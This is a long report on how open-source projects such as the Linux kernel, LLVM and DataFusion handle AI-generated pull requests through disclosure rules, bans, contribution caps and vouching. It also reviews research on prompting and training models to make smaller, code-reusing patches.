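Linux kernel developers tried a formal disclosure rule and abandoned it within a year. According to Tom's Hardware, they learned late in 2025 that a language model had written an entire patch submitted months earlier by Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer who works at Nvidia. People had reviewed and tested the patch, but it still slowed down part of the kernel. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, admitted that the review had been inadequate, partly because the patch carried no AI label.

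Levin then pushed for written rules, which came out with Linux 7.0 (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026). Contributors were to add an `Assisted-by` tag naming the tool and the model, and the tag would stay in the project's permanent history. The kernel's documentation maintainer, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the tag to "LLM" because the longer version gave AI companies free advertising. He also mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying patches. He recalled two arguments for naming the model. Developers could find the affected patches if a court ruled against a particular model, or if that model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw.

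In October 2026, Levin himself proposed dropping the tag. Only about 10% of recent commits had it, and some contributors were deliberately omitting it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). By early November, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, the document that introduced the tag, no longer included it.

The Linux kernel's maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report that they agreed to have this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches to reviewers. The project's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* (January 2026) ask contributors which tools they used, what prompts they gave and which parts of the patch the tools affected. Reviewers can use those details more easily than a tag alone. In a mailing-list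 discussion about removing the tag, one developer did not care about statistics and only wanted to know "how do I review this patch". Another participant thought a standard tag was clearer and easier.

Without the tag, AI-written code will be harder to trace later. LPAR warns that this will make Linux's licence unenforceable in the United States, because people can't claim copyright in the parts a machine wrote and nobody will know which parts those are. That seems too strong, since the Copyright Office guidance that LPAR quotes lets people claim their own contributions, and the kernel contains decades of code from before language models. But the objection shows that disclosure can have a purpose beyond review.

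Other projects set different thresholds for disclosing AI use. Fedora's *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) requires contributors to the Linux distribution to disclose AI use when a significant part of the work comes from a tool. The search engine SearXNG's *AI Policy* requires disclosure of AI use "in any form". Kernel developers exempt spelling corrections, reformatting and purely mechanical changes such as renaming a variable. This exemption avoids a lot of needless paperwork, but unrequested renaming is one way agents make a diff longer.

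### A person who answers for the code

The most widely copied rule comes from LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers. Its developers adopted the rule in January 2026 after seeing more "nuisance contributions" over the previous year, according to LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review all its output before asking anyone else to, and they must be able to answer questions about it. Agents may not post anything without a person's approval. Contributors must also label substantial AI-generated content, which is meant to help reviewers rather than record who wrote what.

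LLVM's developers call a contribution extractive if reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project. A patch that its contributor hasn't read can be extractive even if the code works, because the maintainer has to do the checking that the contributor skipped.

The Linux kernel project attaches the same duty to an older legal procedure, in which each contributor adds a `Signed-off-by` line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. AI agents may not add this line, so a person must, and that person takes responsibility for having reviewed all the AI-generated code. Contributors are also "expected to understand and to be able to defend everything" they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review. According to the project's change history, the drafters strengthened this part of the guidelines after complaints that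 maintainers would have too little power against large numbers of poor contributions.

Apache DataFusion, a program for querying data, welcomes AI-assisted work "with meaningful, task-specific human supervision" but refuses "AI dumps" that nobody has reviewed (November 2026). Its original policy, which Andrew Lamb discussed during drafting, required contributors to understand the core ideas from end to end but allowed them to be unsure about details if they pointed them out. By contrast, the *AI contribution policy* of Autoware, a self-driving software project, requires contributors to be able to explain any line unaided.

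DataFusion's approach might be better at exposing duplicates, because a contributor who could explain all forty lines of the calendar patch might never mention that the code duplicates an existing function. Palisadoes, an open-source group with a very similar policy, suggests that contributors comment on their own pull requests wherever they are unsure, for example about whether a function is safe to call twice at once. Someone submitting the calendar patch could write, "I couldn't find an existing function for reading dates, so I added one." A maintainer who knew about `read_date` would then spot the duplicate in seconds.

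Maintainers can't see whether contributors have read their own patches, so they enforce the rule mainly by asking questions in review. Corbet describes a newcomer who sent the kernel a large batch of machine-generated documentation and then didn't reply when reviewers asked sharp questions. He thought that in the past, anyone who had written that much would have cared enough to defend it. He had also heard of contributors who passed each question to a model and sent back its answer, which makes review questions a much less useful test.

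Many of these policies share wording. LLVM's developers took some of their text from a Fedora draft, webpack's *AI Usage Policy* opens with the same sentences as LLVM's, and Autoware adapted both Fedora's and LLVM's policies. The number of similar policies therefore shows that maintainers find the idea appealing, but it is weak evidence that the rule works.

### Human-written descriptions and beginners' tasks

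Some projects accept generated code but want contributors to communicate in their own words. LLVM's developers "strongly" recommend that contributors write their own pull request descriptions, using AI only to translate or copy-edit them. Palaeoverse's *AI policy*, for a group of palaeontology packages, is stricter and requires a person to open the pull request, talk to the maintainers and write any text that users will see. The *AI POLICY* of Ash, a programming framework, lets contributors submit generated code they have checked but forbids them to present a model's replies as their own words.

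Reviewers often read the description first, and Watanabe's comparison showed that generated ones can be long. Writing the description by hand can also help contributors notice what they can't explain. Kernel developers, by contrast, tell AI assistants to write a detailed message about the problem and the solution, and they let contributors submit AI-written messages as long as they disclose them.

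LLVM also bars AI from issues labeled "good first issue". Maintainers leave these small, non-urgent tasks for newcomers who want to learn the code. A model could fix many of them in minutes, but the project gains little from the fixes themselves. The ban covers experienced developers too, because anyone who automates a task takes the exercise away from a beginner. It doesn't stop newcomers from using AI on other issues, although LLVM's developers advise them to start with small changes that they fully understand.

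This is the clearest attempt to keep review as a way to teach contributors. Apache DataFusion's maintainers share that aim, and in an earlier version of their guide they told reviewers to improve the contributor's understanding as well as the code. In the Palisadoes policy, sharing knowledge is one of the two purposes of review, and maintainers are happy to help a newcomer finish a task even if they could do it faster themselves. They expect to recover the time later if the newcomer stays, which is less likely if a model did the work.

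### Rules about size and duplication

LLVM's policy mentions size but sets no line limit. If a maintainer judges a contribution to be extractive, the contributor can make it smaller, simpler, or more useful. The developers acknowledge that nobody can weigh these factors objectively, so they leave the decision to maintainers.

Icechunk, a storage system for scientific data, addresses large diffs most directly. Its policy describes large diffs as shifting the burden from the contributor to the reviewer. The project asks anyone planning a big AI-assisted change to open an issue first, so that maintainers can decide whether they want the change before there is any code to read. Maintainers may also close a pull request that is too broad to review properly.

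DataFusion's maintainers recommend splitting pull requests of 500 lines or more, whoever wrote them, because reviewers struggle to find enough uninterrupted time for a large one. They also limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. Most pull requests that maintainers label as slop are far smaller than 500 lines, and the calendar patch would be too.

None of the AI rules from LLVM, DataFusion or the kernel's two AI documents covers checking whether the project already has a function before adding it. The duplicates that DataFusion's guide warns about are second pull requests for the same issue. The kernel's rules also refer AI tools to its general coding style, which may cover reuse. The omission is striking given how often agents rewrote existing functions in the reuse experiments. Maintainers may not have noticed the problem, since they rarely give repeated code as a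 reason for closing a pull request.

### The argument over bans

The best argument for a ban is that it spares maintainers from judging the code. To assess the calendar patch fairly, somebody has to read 41 changed lines and know about a function in another file. With a ban, the maintainer can close the pull request as soon as the contributor mentions Claude. In Raskin's collection, breaking the project's AI policy was the most common reason maintainers gave for flagging or closing a pull request.

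Opponents of a ban can point out that maintainers don't need one to refuse a bad patch quickly. The kernel's guidelines let them reject a patch without detailed review, and LLVM's maintainers can post a ready-made reply asking the contributor to explain why the patch is worth a reviewer's time. But that reply can lead to a discussion, which a flat ban avoids.

These rules are hard to enforce. In a kernel mailing-list discussion of the tag, one developer noted that a contributor can deny using AI even when a patch has many signs of it, and there is no definite proof. While developers were writing the kernel's guidelines, Torvalds said in remarks that Briefly reprinted that people who send slop won't label it, so the documentation only reaches "good actors".

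Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, replied in the October debate that projects still need clear expectations even if some people ignore them. Projects also forbid contributors to paste in code under an incompatible licence, and hardly anyone would drop that rule, although reviewers often can't detect violations of it either. One person who replied to Corbet's account of the documentation patches wanted a ban with a simple penalty: exclusion from all kernel discussions for anyone caught breaking it.

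The licence comparison works less well for proof. A maintainer can find the original of copied code and compare the two, but usually has only a suspicion that code is AI-generated. Some bans treat suspicion as enough. The developers of the game engine Fyrox, for instance, reject any pull request "suspected in AI generation". They could therefore reject clumsy code that a beginner wrote without AI. Another reply to Corbet warned that accusing people who deny using AI could become a "witch trial".

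Bans also put honest contributors at a disadvantage, since people who hide their use of a model may still get their patches merged. Disclosure rules create a milder version of this problem. The kernel's guidelines, for example, let maintainers give AI-assisted patches lower priority or refuse them outright. A ban that only honest people follow would still reduce the workload, but those people are also more likely to have read their patches, so the ban may remove some of the best AI-assisted work first.

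Torvalds objects most strongly to judging work by the tool used to produce it. In October he refused to make "stupid rules that say 'you can't use tools for X'", and suggested sarcastically that developers should also give up compilers and write assembly code to prove that they understand their programs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a compiler translates what the programmer wrote and doesn't leave out past events. Reading the source code is therefore enough to know roughly what the compiled program will do, but a developer who has read only their own prompt doesn't know what is in the patch.

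But Torvalds also expects developers to understand their work, so he isn't defending unread patches. Both sides would reject the calendar patch from a contributor who couldn't explain it, but they disagree about whether a maintainer should have to check that the contributor understands it. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, calls the kernel's approach an interesting experiment, since other projects have gone the opposite way. The kernel is unusual in having many paid developers and a budget for AI reviews. A project with two volunteers could reasonably accept losing a few good patches in order to have fewer to judge.

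It is also uncertain whether a ban keeps contributors learning. Under a ban, they can't hand a whole task to a model and present that as acceptable practice. But a newcomer can learn from a model's explanation, and one who gives up without that help learns nothing from the project. LLVM's narrower rule protects the tasks that teach the most and lets people use AI elsewhere.

### Maintainers who use AI but restrict outsiders

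Meilisearch's ban on AI tools applies only to outsiders, so its own developers may still use them. Maintainers have a practical argument for this, though it can look hypocritical. An outsider who spent two hours writing a patch gave the project two hours of work. If the outsider only gave the issue to an agent, a maintainer could do the same and would know better what to ask for.

Andrew Lamb of DataFusion made this case in early 2026, in a discussion of contributors who didn't understand their generated code and answered questions with more generated text. He wrote that reviewers would be more efficient using the models directly, and that the contributors weren't learning anything. *AI Policy*, from the telephone system project Asterisk, repeats the argument and suggests that contributors who don't understand their code research and report the problem instead. Neither project bans AI-assisted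 pull requests from outsiders who do understand them. In the calendar example, a clear report with the date that caused the crash might be more useful than the patch.

Under the kernel's guidelines, maintainers may also suggest a better prompt instead of asking for specific changes to the code. A prompt such as "Use the existing date reader and change nothing else" would take a few seconds to write, but a maintainer who has written it might as well run it and save a round of review.

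Knowing the project also makes it easier to check the result. In *Generative AI for PRs*, emk (2025), a programmer who has used Claude Code on one or two personal projects, compares it to a diligent intern that needs clear instructions and many automatic checks. emk reads all of its code carefully and throws some of it away. Someone replied that giving such detailed instructions takes longer than writing the code, unless the code is full of near-identical lines. In that case, they said, the programmer should remove the repetition instead of having a model produce more.

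Torvalds is also strict about his own AI-written code. According to the report that LPAR quotes, he ends every session with a cleanup pass that takes a couple of hours to run, which includes checking that the code still matches its comments. Few people who send a one-off patch are likely to do the same.

A rule that applies only to outside contributors doesn't cover much of the AI-written code, because project owners and members start many of the agents' pull requests. Their knowledge of the project should help them catch duplicate code, such as a second date parser, but only if they read the patch.

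## How do projects limit and filter pull requests, and who is shut out?

Many projects now cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open, or automatically close those that lack proof of testing or come from an unfamiliar account. These measures apply whatever tool wrote the code, and most take maintainers little effort. But few check whether a patch is bloated or repeats existing code, so they can block a careful newcomer but let through a regular contributor's oversized patch. Newcomers' merge rates had already fallen before GitHub introduced its new limits, and the available studies end too early to show the effects of those limits.

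### GitHub's new settings

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes the effort of contributing before coding agents as a "natural, if imperfect filter". During 2026, the company gave maintainers several ways to make contributing somewhat harder again.

In February 2026, GitHub let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who have permission to change the project's code (GitHub, 2026). In June, it added a cap on how many pull requests each person without that permission can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the cap has to close one, or wait for a maintainer to merge one, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust by adding them to a bypass list. Pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's cap, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down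 the noise*. An organisation can also apply one cap to all its projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

GitHub lets maintainers limit each user's open pull requests to any number from 1 to 1,000, as Choinière told the steering committee of the mapping program GRASS in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (2026). Apache DataFusion allows three. Its maintainers introduced the limit after some contributors opened ten or more in a day, according to Andrew Lamb's *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026).

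Some maintainers set or proposed caps on pull requests before GitHub built them in. In 2022, the note-taking app Joplin allowed applicants to Google Summer of Code one pull request at a time, and anyone whose pull request had serious problems could lose the right to open another. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) also cites an earlier proposal to limit newcomers' pull requests to Jaeger, a monitoring tool.

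GitHub's only evidence that caps work is praise from maintainers. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a platform for AI agents, says the cap has "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program for installing software, says it keeps outside contributions at a level the maintainers can cope with. GitHub chose these comments to promote its own feature, and it doesn't report how many pull requests the projects received before and after they set a cap. The only before-and-after figures in the post are for activity across GitHub, where developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month in mid-2026.

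### Whom a cap slows down

The cap applies to pull requests that are open at the same time, so its effect depends on how quickly maintainers deal with them:

```
most pull requests per week = cap × 7 / days each one stays open
```

Suppose the cap is three open pull requests per contributor. If a maintainer rejects each one after six hours, the contributor can open 84 in a week (3 × 7 / 0.25), but only one a week if each waits three weeks for a proper review. The cap therefore restricts people whose work deserves a long review more than people whose work a maintainer can reject quickly.

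DataFusion's other rules add slightly to this effect. After 14 days without activity, a bot turns a pull request into a draft if it has failing checks, conflicts with newer code, or unanswered requests for changes, which frees a place under the cap. A sound pull request that is waiting for a reviewer still takes up a place.

Caps also do little when many people send one pull request each. In Raskin and colleagues' collection of pull requests labelled as slop, Click's 291 came from 256 accounts, and Transformers' 454 came from 298. Even a lifetime limit of one per account would have let through 88% of them at Click and 66% at Transformers. Caps are better suited to sudden bursts from one person, as happened at DataFusion. GitHub acknowledges that caps don't help when somebody sends pull requests to hundreds of projects at once, and says it is exploring ways to catch that.

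### Large diffs and unplanned changes

A few projects limit size directly. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, has special rules for pull requests of more than 5,000 lines. Maintainers close those from outsiders unless the contributor has discussed the change in an issue and a collaborator has agreed to champion it. Collaborators may open large pull requests but need approval from two members of the project's technical steering committee. They must also write a guide that tells reviewers which files matter, what order to read them in and which parts need the most care. Routine updates to outside libraries, automated pull requests and refactorings that affect only tests are exempt.

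Unlike most of the measures here, this one also restrains trusted contributors. But the policy counts lines added minus lines deleted, so it can miss large rewrites, a common form of over-editing. A patch that replaces 6,000 working lines with 6,000 new ones has a net size of zero, although its diff contains 12,000 changed lines. The policy also doesn't affect the forty-line calendar patch, whose net size is 39.

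Rules about the size of pull requests can conflict with caps on how many can be under review. An outsider who follows DataFusion's advice and splits a large change into five parts can submit only three for review at once. The maintainers suggest posting the whole change as a draft to show how the parts fit together.

Other projects want to agree on a change before anyone submits code. A project in the Apache DataFusion family asks contributors to open an issue before any significant change. One maintainer told Afroz and colleagues in an interview that contributors now have to explain what they intend to fix and how, "and we can just straight up say, hey, no."

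This could prevent duplication as well as unwanted features. If a contributor proposes to write a date parser for the calendar program's importer, a maintainer can reply that `read_date` already exists. But a project gets this benefit only if it asks for a plan, not just a linked issue. Most of the pull requests labelled as slop were already linked to an issue, and the calendar patch would be too, because a user had reported the crash.

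Outsiders can't always start that conversation. Since late June, GitHub has let maintainers restrict new issues to collaborators, which also stops other people from creating issues through discussions or Copilot. If a project does this and still requires an issue before a pull request, an outsider can only work on problems that somebody else has raised in an issue.

### Bots, vouching and automated review

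Bots helped flag or close 119 of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied. In 79 cases, one reason was that the contributor had broken the project's rules, most often by leaving out parts of the description template. In 54, one reason was that the pull request looked AI-generated, and in 12, all at Transformers, one reason was the contributor's account. The warning signs at Transformers include a new account and an unusual number of forks (personal copies of projects) within 24 hours.

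These checks are easy to automate but reveal little about the code. A model can fill in a template in seconds, probably more reliably than a beginner can. A bot at Refined GitHub, a browser extension, asks contributors for a screenshot or video as proof of testing. That seems more relevant, but it can be faked, and a post in Afroz's study describes AI-generated screenshots of an interface that didn't exist. Even genuine proof wouldn't reveal the problem with the calendar patch, because the importer does read the date correctly.

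Vouch, a system that the terminal program Ghostty uses experimentally, relies on personal trust instead. Each project keeps a text file of approved and denounced usernames, with a minus sign marking the denounced ones. When someone opens a pull request, a program checks the file and can close the request automatically if the person isn't approved. Collaborators approve people by writing "vouch" in a comment. A project can also choose to block only people it has denounced.

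Maintainers can read other projects' lists, so a newcomer who has earned trust in one project can be welcome in several. A mistaken denunciation can spread the same way. Vouching also applies to contributors rather than to particular patches, so someone with approval can still submit a date parser to a project that already has one.

An AI reviewer is the filter most likely to find that parser, since it can search the whole project for similar functions, but it may miss the parser, just as coding agents often missed existing code in the reuse experiments. Some projects already use AI reviewers but don't let them decide on their own. One maintainer told Afroz and colleagues that "LLMs are very poor at detecting other LLMs", but a reviewer doesn't need to know who wrote a function to notice that the project already has one like it.

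Afroz and colleagues asked 229 people involved in open source how likely they were to adopt 11 measures. These are the results for seven of them:

| Measure | Likely or very likely to adopt |
| --- | --- |
| Stricter automatic tests | 73% |
| Closing pull requests with obvious red flags, such as drastic rewrites, without review | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their code | 67% |
| Asking about intentions or permission before review | 62% |
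| Flagging pull requests by account age, size or frequency | 58% |
| AI review before human review | 48% |
| Verified identity or endorsement by a trusted member | 39% |

The two most popular measures take little effort because they mostly rely on checks that projects already have. The survey shows which measures people would try, but not whether they work. None of the 11 measures specifically targets repeated code. The calendar patch would pass the project's tests and contains no drastic rewrite.

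### Lamb: put users first

Lamb used to give newcomers priority because his projects needed more people to write code and he saw teaching as an investment in the community. Now the projects receive far more code than anyone can review. Many pull requests come with long descriptions of the code but little explanation of the problem it solves. Regular contributors sometimes wait weeks for him to return to their work, and larger improvements to DataFusion make less progress than he would like.

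In October 2026 he announced that he would favour pull requests from people who use the software. These users know which changes would be useful and can judge whether their agent's output solves the problem. They also have a reason to keep working on a patch until it is right. He will also favour previous contributors, pull requests that other contributors have approved, and people who have had a GitHub account for more than a year and have a reasonable history of work on other projects.

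Someone who hit the calendar crash while importing their own events would do well under this system. They could test the fix on the file that failed, and they might notice that their past events had disappeared. But using the calendar wouldn't teach them that its source code contains `read_date`. Lamb's approach should therefore bring in more changes that people need, without necessarily making patches shorter. He also doesn't explain how he will tell a real user from someone who falsely claims to be one.

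Lamb admits that newcomers can't build a record if maintainers only review patches from people who have one, but he is confident that motivated people will find a way. One way is to get another contributor to approve the patch. DataFusion's guide also encourages people who are waiting for a review to review someone else's work, which helps them learn the code.

### Yang: take over the good patches

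Edward Yang has spent much of his career helping get outside contributions into PyTorch, a library for building AI models. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, from April 2026, he worries less about who sent a patch than about the time lost going back and forth with the contributor. He considers the worst outcome to be a careful review that the contributor never answers. A reply that comes weeks later is almost as bad, because the maintainer has forgotten the details and has to start again.

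If the idea is good and only mechanical changes remain, he recommends that the maintainer take over the patch, have a coding agent finish it, and merge it with credit to the author. For security reasons, the author shouldn't be able to change the patch after that. Maintainers with a limited budget for AI tools can decide how much to spend and choose the most valuable contributions.

For everything else, Yang wants contributors to do more of the work. A maintainer can give each stranger one chance, return anything the author hasn't explained clearly, and close unwanted changes with a brief reason. After a failed first attempt, the contributor has to show that they deserve attention in some way that takes more effort. His advice is for projects whose maintainers still want people to understand the code.

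If the maintainer knew about `read_date`, they could take over the calendar patch and deal with the extra code directly. However, the contributor would learn less, and the project would lose a check on its code if nobody else reviewed the result. Yang says that a project that normally requires one maintainer's approval for outside patches shouldn't require a second after a takeover, even though the maintainer is then approving work that is partly their own.

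Lamb is less willing to take over generated patches, since he could use an AI tool himself. But Yang recommends taking over a patch only when its central idea is good, so they may disagree mostly about how often the idea is good.

### Exemptions, appeals and what maintainers owe

Projects can make their filters less harsh by telling contributors how to get past them. Electron, a toolkit for desktop apps, has a bot that invites contributors to resubmit if it closed their pull request by mistake. Django, a Python framework for websites, has a bot that explains what is wrong with a pull request and how to fix it. Wiles (2026), who is on Django's steering council, reports in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* that this bot is working "surprisingly well", but gives no figures. Wiles also advises maintainers to be especially kind in these messages, and suggests closing contributions at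 weekends so that they can rest.

Exemptions help people who already have a record. *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article in Pipeline Mag, reports that since late October maintainers have been able to lift the cap automatically for anyone with an old enough account or enough merged pull requests in the project. Account age is a weak test of quality. The nearly dormant account that sent Neil three trivial corrections dated from at least 2018, so it would easily have qualified. The article argues for filtering pull requests for reasons that don't depend on the sender, such as a failed build or a second pull request for the same problem. That would be fairer to newcomers, but it still wouldn't detect bloat.

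Exempting regular contributors also leaves much of the review work in place, because they sent most of the additional pull requests that Afroz and colleagues measured. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that the malicious releases in two major attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts that were already trusted. Chiang concludes that projects also need more review capacity and better control of permissions. At GRASS, Choinière left the bypass list empty for now, partly so that the cap would still apply if an attacker took over a familiar contributor's account.

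Some maintainers reply that they never owed strangers a review. In GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month*, one asks how much time to spend on "something that you didn't spend any time on". Yang accepts that stricter treatment makes it harder for beginners to enter open source, but says they can now learn an unfamiliar project with an AI agent that will keep answering their questions. Lamb similarly thinks that AI tools have made open source much less valuable for learning programming.

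This is a good answer to a contributor who demands attention, but the project still needs newcomers, because today's maintainers will eventually leave and their replacements usually begin as outsiders. Afroz and colleagues warn that a project can look healthy for years after it shuts newcomers out, because contributors take a long time to become maintainers. They recommend asking contributors for signs of engagement, such as why a change is necessary and what alternatives they considered. Someone who has worked on the problem can answer quickly, although a model may also learn to produce convincing answers.

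### Newcomers' merge rates

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,117 pull requests to 30 of GitHub's most popular projects. Each was a person's first pull request to that project and addressed an issue that maintainers had labelled suitable for beginners. Maintainers merged 61.9% of them in the year to June 2023, 48.5% in the next year and 42.2% in the year to June 2025. The rate for bug fixes fell from 83.5% to 45.9% over the same period, while the rate for new features stayed near 54%.

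GitHub's new settings can't have caused this fall, because they arrived in 2026. A rise in the number of these pull requests doesn't explain it either. Among those the researchers could sort by type of task, there were 297 in the year to June 2023 and 254 in the year to June 2025. Longer patches don't seem to be the reason, since merged and unmerged pull requests were about the same size. Maintainers may have had less time for newcomers because of other work, or newcomers may have submitted poorer patches with AI. The study didn't record who used AI or check whether experienced contributors' merge rates also fell.

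Newcomers also had fewer suitable tasks. The share of issues labelled for beginners dropped from 0.91% to 0.63% after January 2024, although newcomers still took up about 27% of them. At the video downloader yt-dlp, labelling fell sharply after maintainers introduced protections against spam. Maintainers of the game engine Godot labelled no beginners' tasks for 17 months, and tightened their rules against spam during that time. Hoshikawa and colleagues treat these examples as anecdotal, and other projects cut back on labelling without visibly changing their rules.

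Afroz and colleagues' data end in 2025, so the drop in merge rates they found among one-time contributors also came before GitHub's new settings. To find out what the filters do, researchers would need to compare projects that adopted them with similar projects that didn't, and check how many newcomers returned.

Merge rates alone could be misleading. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests from newcomers and merges the 40 good ones. It then introduces vouching, which keeps out 50 bad pull requests and 20 good ones. The project now merges 20 of the remaining 30, so newcomers' merge rate rises from 40% to 67%, but the project gets half as many good patches from them.

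## Can models be made to write smaller patches with more reuse?

Models can be made to write smaller patches. For repairs to a single function, adding one clause to the request is enough. Training works better, but researchers have tried it only on fairly small models. Tools can also cut unneeded code from a finished patch, but the method that finds most of it also deletes wanted code. Few researchers have tried to increase reuse, and most of these remedies would still leave the calendar program with two date parsers.

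### Asking for a smaller change

Zhu and colleagues gave every model in their function benchmark the same broken functions a second time and added one clause to the request, "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell for all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of functions repaired on the first try rose by 2.3 percentage points to 83.7%. The excess generally fell most for the models that had over-edited most. GPT-5.5 with reasoning went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 started with little excess.

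Stricter wording reduced the excess further in a test with one model, Qwen3-14B:

| Request | Functions repaired | Average excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Write the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Stay within three changed lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

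The three-line limit suits this benchmark, where every repair fits in two lines, but it would rule out many correct fixes in real projects. The benchmark also rewards cautious editing, because each function is already correct except for the planted bugs.

Asking a model for smaller edits can reduce the number of correct repairs. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, asked GPT-4 to make minimal changes to faulty code in Verilog, a language for designing chips. The share of answers that passed the tests with an edit no larger than the reference repair rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but the share that passed at all fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on both measures with the same request. Both models are old, so the result is mainly a reason to check whether a prompt like this reduces correctness.

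Keeping the original code is also a different goal from writing a short patch. The forty-line calendar patch and the three-line fix both remove only the faulty line, so both keep as much of the original as possible. A request for the smallest possible patch would rule out the longer one only if the agent knew that a shorter one existed.

### Do prompts work on whole projects?

Luo and colleagues conclude that prompts asking for small patches barely reduce the size of patches to whole projects. They compared 28 repair systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of November 2025. On average, systems whose instructions explicitly asked for small patches changed 209% more lines than the developers did, compared with 191% more for systems with no such instruction and 50% more for systems whose instructions only hinted at it.

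But nobody ran the same system with and without the instruction. The 28 systems use different models, tools and procedures, and some designers may have added the instruction because their patches were too long. A hint also appeared to work much better than a direct request, which would be odd if the wording were responsible. Luo and colleagues describe the result as an association.

They also counted every changed line, including tests and scripts for reproducing the bug. An agent could follow an instruction to leave existing code alone and still add a hundred lines of tests. Zhu's benchmark has no such files, so the same prompt could work equally well in both settings but appear weaker in whole projects.

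Goel and colleagues planned a direct test and registered their prediction that a prompt of this kind would cut unneeded edits written as part of a fix by at least 20%, but unneeded code left over from debugging by less than 10%. They dropped the experiment after finding that debugging left almost no unneeded code, so the claim that prompts fail on whole projects still lacks a controlled test.

### Training models to edit less

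A user has to repeat a prompt for every task, while training can make small edits the default. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of training Qwen3-4B on programs with planted bugs. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated the known smallest repair. In a variant, it wrote eight repairs of each program and imitated the smallest ones that passed. Preference training used the same repairs to teach the model to favour the smallest passing repair over the largest. Reinforcement learning used the reward that subtracts the excess from a passing repair's score.

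They tested the results on the bug types used in training and on 20 new ones, such as `break` in place of `continue`. They also used LiveCodeBench, a general coding benchmark on which the untrained model scored 32.6%:

| Training | Familiar bugs repaired | New bugs repaired | Average excess on new bugs | Change on LiveCodeBench, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
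| Imitating its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to undo particular bugs, which helps little with new kinds. Its excess was tiny, but that figure covers only the repairs that passed, which were fewer than half. Reinforcement learning had the best balance of repair rate and excess. Its use of 16 attempts per program was at most part of the reason, because with eight the model still repaired 76.3% of the new bugs, with an excess of 0.030.

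Zhu and colleagues then tested the reinforcement-trained models on real Java bugs, each confined to one method. The four-billion-parameter model edited an average of 35 tokens per passing repair, down from 52, and a 14-billion-parameter version edited 34.5, down from 40. The training therefore also led to smaller edits in another language and on bugs that people had written. But the models repaired only 7.0% and 14.5% of the bugs, slightly fewer than before training, so these averages cover only the easiest cases.

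That reward requires knowing the smallest repair, which nobody does for a new issue. Ke and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a model's repairs of the same program with one another:

```
reward = 1 − β × penalty    if the repair passes
reward = 0                  if it fails

penalty = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here z is how far the edit's size is above the average for passing repairs, in standard deviations, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only when enough of the attempts pass, so that the model learns to fix the bug before it learns to keep edits small. Suppose three passing repairs of a 20-line function change 1, 2 and 9 lines, and β is 0.5. Their rewards are about 0.85, 0.82 and 0.60. A long repair that works still scores well above one that fails, which isn't always true of Zhu's reward.

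Ke and colleagues also measured the model before training, which Zhu's comparison of rewards left out. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 164 Python bugs:

| | Passed the tests | Passed with an edit no larger than the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Asked to make minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% |
| Trained on tests alone | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| Trained on tests and edit size | 91.2% | 81.6% |

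Rewarding the model only for passing tests made it more accurate but also made its edits larger. This is the best evidence that test-only rewards can cause over-editing, although it comes from small models and short programs.

Supervised fine-tuning may also work better if it emphasises the code that should stay unchanged. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lines up each broken program with its fixed version and gives extra weight during training to the tokens they share. In one Java example, a loop stops at the first unsuitable option when it should skip to the next, so the fix is to replace `break` with `continue`. Before fine-tuning, the model rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a working fix plus an unnecessary check for empty text, while PAFT changed only that word. At best, PAFT raised the share of bugs fixed on the first try by 65.6%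 relative to ordinary fine-tuning and reduced edit distance by 32.6%. The full method also changes the order of the training examples and trains the model on the prompt as well as the answer, so the extra weight may not explain all of the improvement.

None of these experiments trained a model to search a project for existing functions. A size penalty could encourage reuse indirectly, because calling `read_date` takes fewer lines than writing another parser. But the model has to find `read_date` first. The penalty could also discourage tests, or a refactoring that merges two copies of the same code, since both make the diff longer.

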